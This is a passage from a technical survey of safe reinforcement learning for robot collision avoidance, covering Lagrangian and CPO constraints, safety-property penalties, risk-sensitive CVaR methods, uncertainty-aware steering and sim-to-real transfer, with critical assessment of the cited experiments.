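where η (eta) is the step size. For example, suppose the limit is 0.05 collisions per episode, the robot had 0.12 and the step size is 10. The multiplier rises by 10 × 0.07, or 0.7. If it was 3 before, each collision now costs the robot 3.7 units of reward. If the next batch of episodes has 0.08 collisions per episode, the multiplier rises to 4.0, and if the one after has 0.03, it falls to 3.8. It settles when the observed cost matches the limit, or drops to zero if the robot stays under the limit anyway.

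These measurements are noisy. In a batch of 100 episodes, a robot with a true collision rate of exactly 0.05 will typically have between three and seven collisions, which moves the multiplier by up to 0.2 in either direction by chance.

*Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which limits a vehicle's power use instead of its collisions, shows how the multiplier fits into PPO. One value network estimates future reward and another estimates future cost. For each action, the program calculates how far the expected reward is above average, subtracts λ times how far the expected cost is above average, and uses the result to update the policy.

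The multiplier tends to overshoot. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the update adds up all past violations, which control engineers call integral control. The multiplier keeps rising as long as the robot exceeds the limit, even if collisions are already falling quickly. By the time the robot meets the limit, the multiplier is too high and the policy becomes overcautious. The multiplier then falls until collisions return. Stooke and colleagues damped this cycle by adding two terms, one for the size of the current violation and one for how fast the collision rate is changing.

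*PPO-EAL* (2026) instead subtracts a quadratic penalty, (β/2)(J_C − d)², whenever the cost J_C exceeds the limit d. This raises the effective weight on collisions from λ to λ + β(J_C − d). With β = 10 and the violation of 0.07 from the example, the weight immediately rises by 0.7, and the increase disappears as soon as the robot is back within the limit.

The method still needs tuning. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that results depended heavily on the multiplier's learning rate, which plays the same role as η here. A designer who switches from a penalty to a limit may therefore still have a number that is hard to choose, the learning rate instead of the penalty.

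With a limit of zero, the multiplier can rise but never fall, because the observed cost can't be negative. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a limit of zero for collisions between agents and caps the multiplier. Once the multiplier reaches the cap, the constraint becomes a fixed penalty of that size.

### Constrained policy optimisation in Reinforced Imitation

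Pfeiffer, Shukla and colleagues (2018) believed that *Reinforced Imitation* was the first work to apply constrained reinforcement learning to mapless navigation. It used constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which extends an algorithm that restricts how far each update may change the policy. Within that range, CPO looks for the change that raises the return most while keeping the estimated cost under a set limit. CPO therefore applies the limit directly at every update, instead of through a penalty whose weight is adjusted over many updates.

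Pfeiffer and colleagues used a Turtlebot 2 and min-pooled its 1,080 laser readings into 36. They first trained the policy to imitate routes from the map-based ROS planner, then trained it further with CPO in simulation. A collision did not end the episode, and the robot usually stayed in contact for about four steps. They therefore set the limit to 0.4, which corresponds to about 0.1 crashes per episode, and kept the discount factor for the cost close to 1.

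They compared the constrained policies with policies that had the same imitation training but a fixed collision penalty. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot reached about as many goals in training as with the constraint but crashed much more often. With a penalty of 1.0, it crashed about as rarely as with the constraint but reached fewer goals. In unseen maps, both penalty policies had lower success rates than the matching constrained policy.

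This is direct evidence for using a limit, but it is weaker than it looks. Pfeiffer and colleagues tried only two penalties, a factor of ten apart, and a value in between might have done as well as the constraint. They also tuned the limit, testing values from 0 to 0.6 in a simple environment. When they trained a policy several times, they plotted only the best run.

The constraint also caused a temporary drop in the robot's success rate. Early in training, collisions were far above the limit, so the updates concentrated on reducing them and the robot partly unlearned how to reach the goal. The policies with fixed penalties showed no such drop. Imitation helped because the robot still had some goal-reaching behaviour to build on. Without imitation, and with a reward only for arrival, the constrained robot mostly learned to avoid collisions and seldom reached the goal.

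The best constrained policy succeeded in 79% of 200 runs in two unseen simulated maps. It had no crashes in five runs on the physical robot, where a policy trained with CPO but without imitation averaged 0.6 crashes per run and one trained only by imitation averaged 1.6. Pfeiffer and colleagues did not run the fixed-penalty policies on the physical robot, so the physical trials do not compare limits with penalties.

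*GUARD* (2023), a benchmark with several kinds of simulated robot, found that Lagrangian methods were the safest overall. Methods based on CPO kept the reward high but became less safe as tasks grew more complex.

### What a limit can and cannot promise

A limit is easier to state than a penalty. A building manager can say that one collision in 1,000 trips is acceptable, but not that each collision should carry a penalty of 630 units of reward. A limit also means the same thing when the designer changes the reward. If every other reward doubles, a fixed penalty becomes half as important, while a Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty to keep collisions within the limit.

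Once the multiplier stops changing, however, it is a fixed penalty. With λ fixed at 3.8, the policy maximises J_R − 3.8J_C + 3.8d. The last term is the same for every policy, so a fixed penalty of 3.8 per collision would give the same best policy. The benefit of the Lagrangian method is that it searches for that number automatically.

A limit on the average number of collisions also does not guarantee that any single run is safe. Suppose a shortcut has a 10% chance of a crash and a longer route has none. A robot with a limit of 0.05 collisions per episode can take the shortcut on half its trips and meet the limit exactly. It can also meet the limit by never crashing in 19 rooms out of 20 and crashing every time in the last one.

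Strict limits are hard to enforce because the program has to measure rare events. If the limit is one collision in 1,000 episodes and the robot meets it exactly, about 90% of batches of 100 episodes contain no collision. A batch with one collision has a measured collision rate ten times the limit. One solution is to also count close approaches, which happen more often.

### Safety properties and the violation rate

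Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, argue against constraints for a different reason. If the cost is 1 on contact and 0 otherwise, the robot has to crash many times before the network can estimate which situations are dangerous, even though the designer already knows that driving forward is wrong when an obstacle is just ahead.

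A safety property expresses this knowledge as a rule with two parts. The first part gives a range for each input of the network, and the second names an action that the policy must not choose anywhere in that range. Marchesini and colleagues used a robot with 11 laser readings, scaled from 0 to 1, and two inputs for the goal's position. One of their properties reads:

If the front reading is between 0 and 0.05, and the other inputs have any value, do not drive forward.

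They chose 0.05 because their robot needed at least that much distance to turn away at top speed. If the policy still drives forward for a quarter of the possible inputs in this range, its violation rate for the property is 25%.

An exact calculation is too slow to repeat during training, so Marchesini and colleagues estimated the rate by sampling. The program draws random inputs from the range, runs them through the network and counts the forbidden choices. For ten partly trained networks and three properties, 10,000 samples gave an average rate of 76.2%, compared with 76.5% from exhaustive verification. Sampling took 0.06 seconds instead of 157. But it can miss a small dangerous region, so it can't prove that a policy never breaks a rule.

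When the robot enters a situation that a property covers, the program subtracts the violation rate from the reward. The penalty reflects what the policy would do in many similar situations, including ones in which the robot has never crashed. If the robot gets into an unsafe situation that no property covers, the program adds one around it.

In an unseen simulated scene, policies with this property-based penalty averaged 7.7 successes at a mean cost of 17.9. PPO with a Lagrangian limit had almost the same cost, 18.2, but only 2.5 successes. Policies penalized for each collision averaged 6.4 successes at a cost of 25.5. PPO without any safety term had the most successes, 10.0, and the highest cost, 52.0.

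### CROP: collecting properties during training

Hand-written properties cover only the dangers that the designer thinks of. Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023), in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore developed CROP, which builds the properties from the robot's own collisions. It works as follows:

1. When the robot collides, the program takes the inputs and the action from the step before. It creates a property that covers slightly lower values of each input and forbids that action.
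2. It compares the new property with stored ones that cover the same inputs and forbid the same action. Two properties count as different if at least one input is in a danger range in either of them and their ranges for that input are more than 0.1 apart.
3. If the properties are similar, the program merges them. For instance, front readings of 0.02–0.05 and 0.03–0.06 become 0.02–0.06.
4. It samples 10,000 points to estimate the violation rate and subtracts the result from the reward.
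5. It empties the store at the start of each episode, which keeps the number of properties manageable.

Merging can make a rule too broad. The combined range may include situations the robot never encountered, and the forbidden action may be safe in some of them.

The simulated robot had 21 laser readings covering all directions and a choice of six movements. Marzari and colleagues compared CROP with three other ways of training PPO: a penalty for each collision, a penalty based on hand-written properties, and a Lagrangian limit. They trained every method ten times, with fixed obstacles and with moving ones. Collisions did not end an episode. In a scene that the policies had not met in training, the results were:

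| Method | Mean successes | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| CROP | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| Collision penalty | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| Hand-written properties | 8.2 | 84.9 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 4.0 | 2.1 |

CROP did best on both measures, but its lead over the ordinary collision penalty is small enough to be due to chance. The two large differences are more informative.

The policies trained with hand-written properties reached nearly as many goals as the others but collided far more. Their training penalised only the situations those properties described, so a robot could hit an obstacle in some other way without losing any reward. When the researchers exhaustively checked the trained networks against five hand-written rules, these policies had the second-lowest total violation rate, behind CROP, despite having by far the most collisions in the unseen scene. A low violation rate on a short list of rules is weak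 evidence that a robot avoids collisions in general.

Lagrangian PPO matched the collision penalty's low cost but had fewer than half as many successes. This is stronger evidence against that set-up than against limits in general. The researchers set the limits to the average cost of the penalty methods, 5 with fixed obstacles and 12 with moving ones, and used standard settings for the networks. They attribute the poor result partly to the difficulty of tuning the multiplier. They also ran CROP on a physical TurtleBot3 but reported no collision counts.

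### Making the Lagrangian method reach the goal

Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, changed the Lagrangian method so that the limit would not crowd out the task. Their robot had seven laser readings and could drive forward, turn left or turn right. They wrote three rules as scenarios, which are small programs that watch the sequence of actions and block some of them:

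- After a turn in one direction, do not turn straight back.
- Do not turn more than 180 degrees in one direction, because turning the other way is shorter.
- Do not turn if the goal is straight ahead and the path is clear.

During training, the robot could still choose a blocked action, but each time it did, the cost for that rule rose by 1. All three rules prevent wasted movement, not collisions. The experiment therefore shows whether a robot can learn to obey limits without giving up its task, but not how well limits prevent collisions.

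The researchers started the multipliers at zero and began updating them only once the robot had succeeded in more than 60% of its last 100 episodes. This avoids the problem Pfeiffer and colleagues saw, where the robot unlearned how to reach the goal. They also capped the combined weight of the multipliers at one half and gave the rest to the reward. The cap keeps the reward important, but it means the program can't increase the penalty indefinitely if the robot keeps breaking a rule.

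The success rate rose from about 87% with ordinary PPO to about 95%, and the unwanted behaviour almost disappeared, including the back-and-forth turning that had previously occurred about 13 times per episode. A standard Lagrangian method also reduced the violations but did not reach a high success rate.

Corsi and colleagues also compared their method with fixed penalties for breaking the rules, but they used a penalty of 1.0 when comparing success rates and 0.05 when comparing violations. A penalty between the two might have done well on both measures.

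A low average rate of violations does not guarantee that a network will always obey a rule. The researchers used exhaustive verification on 60 networks trained with all three rules. They proved that 38 of them always obeyed the rule against turning back and forth, but found inputs for which the other 22 broke it.

### Paying attention to the worst runs

Distributional reinforcement learning can also make a robot more careful about rare bad outcomes, because it estimates the distribution of returns that might follow an action instead of only their average. One common design, the implicit quantile network (IQN), takes a fraction such as 0.1 as an extra input and outputs the return that the worst 10% of outcomes fall below.

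Learning the distribution of returns does not by itself make a robot cautious. Kich and colleagues trained distributional policies for a TurtleBot3 but did not use the distributions to avoid risk. Their best policy succeeded in all 60 physical trials, but so did a version of DDPG that estimated only average returns and replayed selected past steps more often.

To make the robot cautious, the program can rank actions by their conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst outcomes. Suppose a robot has tried two routes ten times each. The shortcut returned 10 in nine runs and −10 in the tenth, which ended in a crash, so its average is 8. The detour returned 7 every time. A robot that compares averages takes the shortcut. Averaging only the worst 20% of runs, which is two per route, gives (−10 + 10)/2 = 0 for the shortcut and 7 for the detour, so a robot that ranks by CVaR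 takes the detour.

The same measure can replace the average in a cost limit. Suppose one policy spends two steps too close to an obstacle in every run, while another spends 40 such steps in five runs out of 100 and none in the rest. Both average two such steps per run, but over the worst 10% of runs the first policy averages two and the second averages 20. A limit of 10 on the average over the worst runs would rule out the second policy.

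He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, applied such a limit to mapless navigation with a simulated TurtleBot3. The cost was 1 at each step within 0.5 m of an obstacle, and a distance below 0.4 m counted as a collision. Their method, VIA, also gives the policy a running cost budget as an input, so it can behave differently in a run that has already had many unsafe steps. They built all seven methods on TD3, a refinement of DDPG with two critics:

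| Method | What it limits | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Nothing | 76.7% | 15.0% |
| TD7 | Nothing | 78.0% | 12.0% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Average cost | 64.0% | 36.0% |
| RCPO | Average cost | 90.0% | 4.0% |
| WCSAC | Cost of the worst runs | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| CVaR-CPO | Cost of the worst runs | 76.0% | 24.0% |
| VIA | Cost of the worst runs | 98.3% | 1.7% |

He and colleagues attribute the high collision rate of SAC-Lagrangian to its limit on the average, but their results do not show that limiting the average generally leads to more collisions. RCPO also limits the average, and it had fewer collisions than two of the three methods that limit the worst runs. Two of the constrained methods crashed more than TD3, which had no limit. VIA's lead over RCPO is also uncertain, because it amounts to about one crash across five training runs tested on ten fixed trips each.

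To enforce the limit, VIA adjusts the multiplier using the 90th percentile of the cost plus the average cost, instead of the CVaR. For the policy with 40 unsafe steps in each of five runs out of 100, the 90th percentile is 0 and the average is 2. Their sum is well below the limit of 10, so the multiplier would fall even though the CVaR is twice the limit. In 500 trials on a physical Jackal robot, VIA's collision rate was 8.0%.

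Too much attention to bad outcomes can make a robot fail. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, tested a simulated boat that steered by sonar among obstacles and whirlpools it could not sense. They trained an ordinary IQN on all outcomes, then had it choose actions by considering only the worst ones:

| Outcomes considered when choosing | Success, easy course | Success, hard course |
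|---|---|---|
| Worst 25% | 30.7% | 17.3% |
| Worst 50% | 54.7% | 43.3% |
| Worst 75% | 92.0% | 67.3% |
| All | 92.7% | 73.3% |

Nearly all the failures were collisions or exits from the test area, which the researchers counted together. A boat that keeps retreating from obstacles could fail by leaving the area. By contrast, when He and colleagues narrowed their limit from the worst 90% of runs to the worst 10%, collisions fell from 12.0% to 1.7%. One likely reason is that VIA included caution throughout training, while the boat was made cautious only afterwards and had never been trained to drive that way.

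Zhang and colleagues' own method, PAIQN, trains the boat with different attitudes to risk by randomly weighting good and bad outcomes. After training, it considers all outcomes but gives slightly more weight to the bad ones. On the hard course it succeeded in 86.7% of runs. The same network succeeded in 82.7% when it weighted all outcomes equally, so most of the gain over the ordinary IQN came from the varied training. With a simulated indoor drone, PAIQN's success rate was 84.3%, compared with 70.2% for the best fixed setting of the IQN, but its collision rate was also slightly higher, at 7.0% compared with 6.2%.

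The right amount of caution may also change during a run. *DiffCVaR* (2026) trains a robot to adjust its tolerance for risk as it moves, because a fixed tolerance can make the robot too cautious in dense, fast-changing surroundings.

### Slowing down or steering away when unsure

A distribution of returns captures chance events that occurred in training, such as a pedestrian who sometimes turns left and sometimes right. It may be badly wrong in situations unlike those in training. To detect such situations, researchers often train several networks on different samples of the same data. The networks' outputs tend to differ more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. A second technique uses dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, and measures how much the output changes.

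In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) used both techniques to let a robot learn from gentle crashes. Each network takes a sensor reading, such as a camera image, and a planned series of movements, and outputs a score for how likely a collision is. The program averages the scores, adds a multiple of their standard deviation and converts the result into a probability. It then multiplies this probability by the square of the robot's speed to get the plan's collision cost.

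For example, an average score of −3 corresponds to a collision probability of 4.7%. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the program adds one standard deviation to the average, the result is −1, which corresponds to 27%. The collision cost is then 5.7 times as high at the same speed. To return to the earlier cost, the robot would have to slow from 1.2 m/s to about 0.5 m/s.

Kahn and colleagues tested this on a simulated and a real quadrotor and on a real radio-controlled car. With their method, the robots had substantially fewer dangerous collisions during training than with methods that ignored uncertainty. Unlike the model-free policies above, the method needs an approximate model of how the robot moves, which it uses to compare plans.

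Slowing down is not always safe, because a moving person or vehicle can still hit a robot that has stopped. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, therefore left speed out of the calculation and had the robot steer away from uncertain areas. Their robot chooses among 11 short movements by the lowest value of

200 × variance + 25 × collision probability + 2 × time to the goal

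where the variance measures how much the predicted collision probabilities differ. Suppose two movements both have a predicted collision probability of 5%. The direct one passes an unfamiliar pedestrian, and its predictions have a variance of 0.04, which adds 8 to its score. The other goes round and takes 1.5 seconds longer, but its variance is only 0.001. It adds 0.2 for uncertainty and 3 for the extra time, so the robot goes round.

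Early in training, the weight on the variance is strongly negative, which makes the robot seek out unfamiliar situations and learn from them. The weight then rises to 200. The final system uses five networks with 20 dropout samples each, and these 100 predictions take 32 milliseconds per step.

Lütjens and colleagues tested the robot in simulation with disturbances absent from its training, such as noisy or missing observations of a pedestrian. It had fewer collisions than a version that did not account for uncertainty. However, it received each pedestrian's position, velocity and size directly, so the tests do not show whether the method would recognise an unfamiliar obstacle in a raw laser scan.

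## Preparing the policy for a physical robot

A policy that rarely collides in simulation can still crash on a physical robot, because it was trained with simulated sensors and motors that behave differently from the real ones. These differences make up the simulation-to-reality gap. A designer can train the policy to tolerate them, correct the simulator, simplify the policy's inputs, or continue training on the physical robot.

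### How each difference causes a collision

**Sensor noise** makes gaps look wider or narrower than they are. If the robot passes a door frame with 5 cm to spare and the reading is 6 cm too long, a policy trained on exact distances may steer into the frame. Noise can also make a usable gap look too narrow. If the software keeps the shortest of 30 neighbouring beams, as in *Reinforced Imitation*, and each reading has a random error of about 3 cm, the shortest reading from a flat wall will be about 6 cm too short on average.

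**Missed obstacles** are more dangerous, because the policy cannot react to them. If a robot drives at 2 m/s towards a person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s, and the detector misses the person for half a second, they get 1.75 m closer before the policy can respond.

**Delay** means that the policy reacts to where things were a moment ago. This lengthens the stopping distance and makes the robot overshoot its turns. A robot turning at 1 radian per second with a delay of 0.14 s turns about 8 degrees too far, which puts it 28 cm off course after another 2 m.

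**The drive** may respond more slowly or quickly than in the simulator. For NavRL++, Xu and colleagues simulated controllers that took 0.32 to 1.12 s to complete most of a change in speed. If the speed decays exponentially after a stop command, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels about another 15 cm with the fastest controller and 50 cm with the slowest.

**Contact physics** covers friction, slipping and the shapes of colliding bodies, all of which simulators approximate. Honda and colleagues point out that tyre slip and suspension dominate a car's behaviour near the limit of its grip, where they are hard to model. Shape matters even at low speed, as in *CueLearner* (2025), where a four-legged robot scraped obstacles because the simulator had simplified the shape of its body.

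**Simulated pedestrians** often give way too readily. Many follow a rule called optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), under which everyone shares the work of avoiding a collision. According to *DR-MPC* (Han, Thomas and colleagues, 2024), a policy trained among such pedestrians becomes dangerously aggressive and forces people to move out of its way. The usual remedy, making the robot invisible to the pedestrians, reduces the aggression but prevents the policy from learning how the robot's movements affect people.

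### NavRL++: fine-tuning with simulated faults

Xu and colleagues measured how much several of these differences matter. They first trained their policy in a clean simulation, with 1,024 robots running in parallel. They then fine-tuned it at a quarter of the original learning rate, with five kinds of fault:

- random noise in the distances, the obstacles' positions and velocities, and the robot's own position and velocity
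- a 30% chance that a detected moving obstacle disappears from the input
- sensor data that arrive up to 0.1 s late
- commands that take effect up to 0.04 s late
- a controller gain, which sets how strongly the drive corrects errors in speed, up to 40% above or below normal

The delays are based on measurements, and 30% is a conservative estimate of how often the detector fails. The two stages took about 200 hours in total on a graphics card and gave the policy more than 80,000 hours (about nine years) of simulated experience. Without the curriculum of rising obstacle density, the success rate after fine-tuning was about 10 percentage points lower.

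To measure the effect of each fault, Xu and colleagues took a policy trained only in the clean simulation and tested it among moving obstacles. Missed detections lowered its success rate by more than 5 percentage points at every obstacle density. Noise, delays and changes in the drive each lowered it by about 1 to 3 points. All the faults together lowered it by more than 10 points, and by more than 15 in the densest scenes. They also made the robot's motion about 2.5 times as jerky.

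This ranking suggests that a designer should improve the detector before modelling the motors in detail, but the ranking depends on the chosen ranges. Losing 30% of detections is a severe fault, while a robot moving at 2 m/s travels at most 28 cm during a delay of up to 0.14 s. A robot with a good detector and a slow computer could have the opposite ranking.

The researchers then compared policies with and without a memory of the last two seconds, before and after fine-tuning. All the faults were present in these tests. The table shows success rates averaged over three obstacle densities, with 10,000 runs at each.

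| Policy | Stationary obstacles only | Stationary and moving | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, clean training | 99.3% | 86.4% | 92.9% |
| No memory, fine-tuned | 68.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| Memory, clean training | 99.7% | 81.3% | 90.5% |
| Memory, fine-tuned | 99.9% | 88.3% | 94.1% |

Fine-tuning improved the policy with memory by 7 points among moving obstacles but did not help the policy without memory. Memory reduces the effect of missed detections. The policy's history contains five moments, each half a second apart. If the detector misses a person 30% of the time, independently at each moment, it misses the person at all five only 0.24% of the time. Real detectors miss a person at all five more often than this, because a person behind a pillar stays hidden for several moments in a row.

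However, lack of memory does not fully explain the other result. The policy without memory got much worse only in scenes where nothing moved, even though the scenes with moving obstacles contained the same stationary obstacles. It may have come to depend on moving obstacles in its input. The overall benefit among moving obstacles is also modest. The final system beat the policy with no memory and no fine-tuning by only 2 points there, though it also kept the smoother motion that memory brings.

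The final policy also had to make decisions often enough:

| Decisions per second | Stationary obstacles only | Stationary and moving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.5% | 72.9% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 86.6% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 88.2% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 88.3% |

A robot that moves at 2 m/s and makes two decisions per second travels 1 m between decisions. Increasing the rate above 20 decisions per second brought almost no benefit. The physical robots ran at 20 decisions per second, and the network needed only 4.1 milliseconds for each decision.

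The researchers next moved the policy to Gazebo, a second simulator with different physics, sensor models and robot mass. They ran 100 trials at each density:

| Method | Stationary obstacles only | Stationary and moving |
|---|---|---|
| NavRL++ | 99–100% | 81–94% |
| NavRL, the earlier version | 75–83% | 50–68% |
| ViGO, a conventional planner | 86–91% | 57–71% |
| EGO-Planner, for stationary obstacles | 99–100% | Not tested |

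In a second simulator, NavRL++ averaged about 87% among moving obstacles, close to its result in the original, so it did not depend heavily on one simulator's quirks. But two simulators can simplify the same things, such as how people move. Among stationary obstacles, the learned policy only matched EGO-Planner, which moved more smoothly.

The physical trials used the same policy on a quadcopter and a legged Unitree Go2, without tuning it for either. In these demonstrations, the robots avoided pedestrians, explored unknown spaces and inspected indoor surfaces. Xu and colleagues do not report the number of runs or collisions, and a separate filter could correct unsafe commands, so the policy's own collision rate cannot be calculated from the trials. The researchers also note that the policy may hesitate or oscillate in passages with less than 10 to 20 cm of clearance on each side.

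### Domain randomisation and its price in caution

Fine-tuning with random faults is a form of domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's properties so that the policy learns to tolerate differences. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) traces the method's use in navigation to 2017, when Fereshteh Sadeghi and Sergey Levine trained a collision-avoidance policy entirely on simulated camera images. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) reports that this policy flew a real quadrotor.

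Varying the layout of the training rooms works in a similar way. Jestel and colleagues trained a policy on four types of map, and it then steered a physical robot around traffic cones, footballs and other objects that were absent from training.

A policy trained without randomisation can succeed in simulation and still fail on a physical robot. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) compared policies trained with and without randomisation. Both kept the bicycle upright about equally often in simulation, but the policy trained without it made the physical bicycle vibrate strongly and fall immediately.

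Wide randomisation makes a policy cautious. The fastest and slowest drives in NavRL++ need about 15 cm and 50 cm to stop from 1 m/s. With 30 cm of free space ahead, a robot with the slow drive should go no faster than about 0.6 m/s, while one with the fast drive could stop from 2 m/s. A policy whose inputs don't reveal which robot it is controlling must limit both to 0.6 m/s. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), a study on robot arms, describes the policies that result from wide randomisation as "robust but inefficient".

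Memory can recover some of the lost speed, because a policy that receives the robot's recent velocities can detect that the robot responds quickly and brake later. The designer can also choose the ranges more carefully. One approach described in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* widens them as the policy improves, and another, SimOpt, adjusts them until simulated runs match real ones.

Randomisation suits properties that the designer can't capture with one measurement, such as the grip of different floors or the differences between robots in a fleet. Even a single robot can vary. Han and colleagues found that their robot's acceleration depended on its battery charge. But randomisation prepares the policy only for differences that the designer included. In *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility* (2026), a small vehicle trained with randomisation used only a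 camera to avoid the obstacle in every physical trial, but it began its manoeuvre at a different point than in simulation, partly because the lighting and materials looked different.

### Giving the policy simpler inputs

A designer can also keep some differences between simulation and reality out of the policy's input. A simulated camera image never looks quite like a real one, but a distance of 2 m to a wall means the same in simulation as on the robot. NavRL++ receives distances and a list of moving obstacles instead of images, so the same policy can work with a depth camera, a lidar or both.

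Using simple inputs moves part of the gap between simulation and reality into the software that produces those inputs, which helps explain why missed detections did the most damage. Simple inputs therefore suit robots with cameras and a reliable detector, but they offer less to a robot with a planar lidar, whose readings are already similar in simulation and reality. They also don't address delays or a drive that responds differently from the simulated one.

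### Measuring the robot and correcting the simulator

If the drive is the main problem, the designer can measure how the robot responds and build that response into the simulator. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EIDA*, did this without modelling the motors or legs:

1. They drove the robot and recorded the commands, its positions and the velocities that its own software reported. The training data for a Unitree Go2 covered about 44 minutes.
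2. They trained a small network to predict how far the robot moves and turns in the next step from its reported velocity, the current command and the five previous commands.
3. They fitted a separate linear formula to predict the next reported velocity.
4. They put both models into a simple two-dimensional simulator and trained the navigation policy there with SAC. The policy received the current reported velocity and the five before it.

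Training the policy took about five minutes. On the physical robot, neither model runs, because the real motion and velocity readings take their place.

The separate formula for velocity is useful because the robot's software estimates velocity imperfectly, and the policy has to work with those estimates. When the researchers instead trained the policy with velocity calculated from the predicted motion, success in a simulated test fell from 81.7% to 53.0%. The calculated velocity measured the robot's motion more directly, but it made the policy worse because it did not match what the policy received in the test.

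That test used a wheeled Jackal in 100 obstacle courses from the BARN competition, simulated in Gazebo. The researchers compared their full method with a baseline that used the simulator's standard motion rule and only the current velocity:

| Training | Success | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard motion rule | 71.2% | 26.9% | 1.9% |
| Measured response | 81.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% |

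Collisions fell by almost 18 points, but success rose by only 10 because timeouts increased. The measured motion model helped more when combined with the other components. Alone, it raised success by less than 2 points, but removing it from the full method lowered success by about 9 points.

The difference on a physical Go2 was much larger. Qian and colleagues ran each policy ten times in a curved passage and ten times in a scene with separate groups of obstacles. The baseline collided in 16 of its 20 runs, while the policy trained on the measured response reached the goal without a collision in all 20.

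This is strong evidence that a mismatch in the drive can cause collisions. It does not show that measuring works better than randomisation, because the baseline used neither. The source of the improvement is also uncertain. For commands in the range used on the physical robot, the fitted model predicted turns more accurately than the standard rule did, but its predictions of position were not consistently better. Better turning could matter a great deal in narrow passages. In one simulated run, the baseline drifted sideways, corrected its heading abruptly and swung its rear into an obstacle.

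Measuring the robot suits a designer who has it at hand and expects it to stay much the same. A heavier payload or a slippery floor could outdate the measurements. The method also does not model localisation errors, so it would not prepare the policy for a goal that appears in the wrong place.

### Does a more realistic simulator help?

Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking Sim2Real* that a less realistic simulator can be better for training robots that navigate with a depth camera. They trained policies for three different legged robots in two kinds of simulation. In the full-physics version, a controller moved the robot's legs and the simulator calculated the forces 240 times per second. In the simple version, the program used the commanded velocity to calculate where the robot should be one second later and placed it there, unless that would cause a collision.

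They tested the policies on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in an office lobby of 325 m². Each type of training had 15 runs, from three policies on five routes:

| Training simulation | Success | Close approaches per run |
|---|---|---|
| Full physics, Habitat simulator | 40% | 41.2 |
| Full physics, iGibson simulator | About 67% | 12.9 |
| Simple motion, Habitat | 100% | 3.1 |
| Simple motion with measured errors, Habitat | 100% | 2.5–2.8 |

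The researchers counted a collision whenever the robot came within 20 cm of an obstacle. Spot's built-in collision avoidance stayed on and intervened at 10 cm. The results therefore show which policies kept their distance, but they don't show how often the robot would have crashed without this protection.

Truong and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. The first is that simple simulation runs faster, so policies get more practice. In one comparison, a simple-motion policy got ten times as many training steps in three days as a full-physics policy got in seven. Its success rate was 12 percentage points higher even when both were tested with full physics. The second reason is that policies can learn a detailed simulator's errors. For one of the robots, a full-physics policy succeeded in 49.8% of runs in one simulator but only 22.3% in the other.

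The experiment does not show how much each reason contributed, because no full-physics policy was trained as much as the simple-motion ones. The speed advantage has probably shrunk since 2022. NavRL++ trained in a physics simulator with 1,024 robots at once, although its policy also commanded velocities and a separate controller ran the motors.

The Go2 trials show the limits of simple simulation. Their baseline also came from a fast simulator with a simple motion rule, but it collided in most runs. Spot may have done better because it moved at no more than 0.5 m/s, while the Go2 could reach 1 m/s in tighter spaces. Spot's built-in protection could also prevent contact.

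A simple simulator is therefore a good choice for a slow robot whose controller follows velocity commands reliably. For a faster robot or narrower gaps, the designer should add the robot's measured response to those commands to the simulator. Truong and colleagues agree that detailed physics is still essential for tasks that depend on contact, such as controlling legs directly or handling objects.

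### Continuing the training on the physical robot

Training on the physical robot removes the need to predict the drive's response or the sensors' errors. But the robot learns by trying commands that may be bad, so it needs protection from them. After a crash, someone or something also has to return it to a place where it can continue.

Han and colleagues trained a Jackal robot with zero to four people nearby, starting from a conventional controller that follows a path. At first the policy mostly copied this controller, then gradually learned when to depart from it. Virtual corridors kept the robot away from walls. At each step, the software checked whether the current situation resembled earlier ones. If it didn't, the software predicted the next two seconds, assuming that people would keep walking as before. If a command looked unsafe, the software replaced it with the safe command closest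 to the path controller's.

After a violation, training resumed from the nearest acceptable position instead of a fixed starting point, which made resets quicker. The robot collected 3.75 hours of driving data, but the whole process took about 15 hours because of resets, battery charging and pauses to update the network.

The researchers then drove each policy six times through test loops with people. They counted warnings, which mean that the robot came too close to a person or to the edge of its corridor:

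| Policy | Corridor warnings per loop | Person warnings per loop | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in simulation | 3.2 | 0.5 | 175 |
| Trained in simulation with delays and other limits added | 1.5 | 0.7 | 161 |
| Hand-written safety rules | 0.3 | 1.0 | 158 |
| Trained on the robot | 0.0 | 0.3 | 146 |

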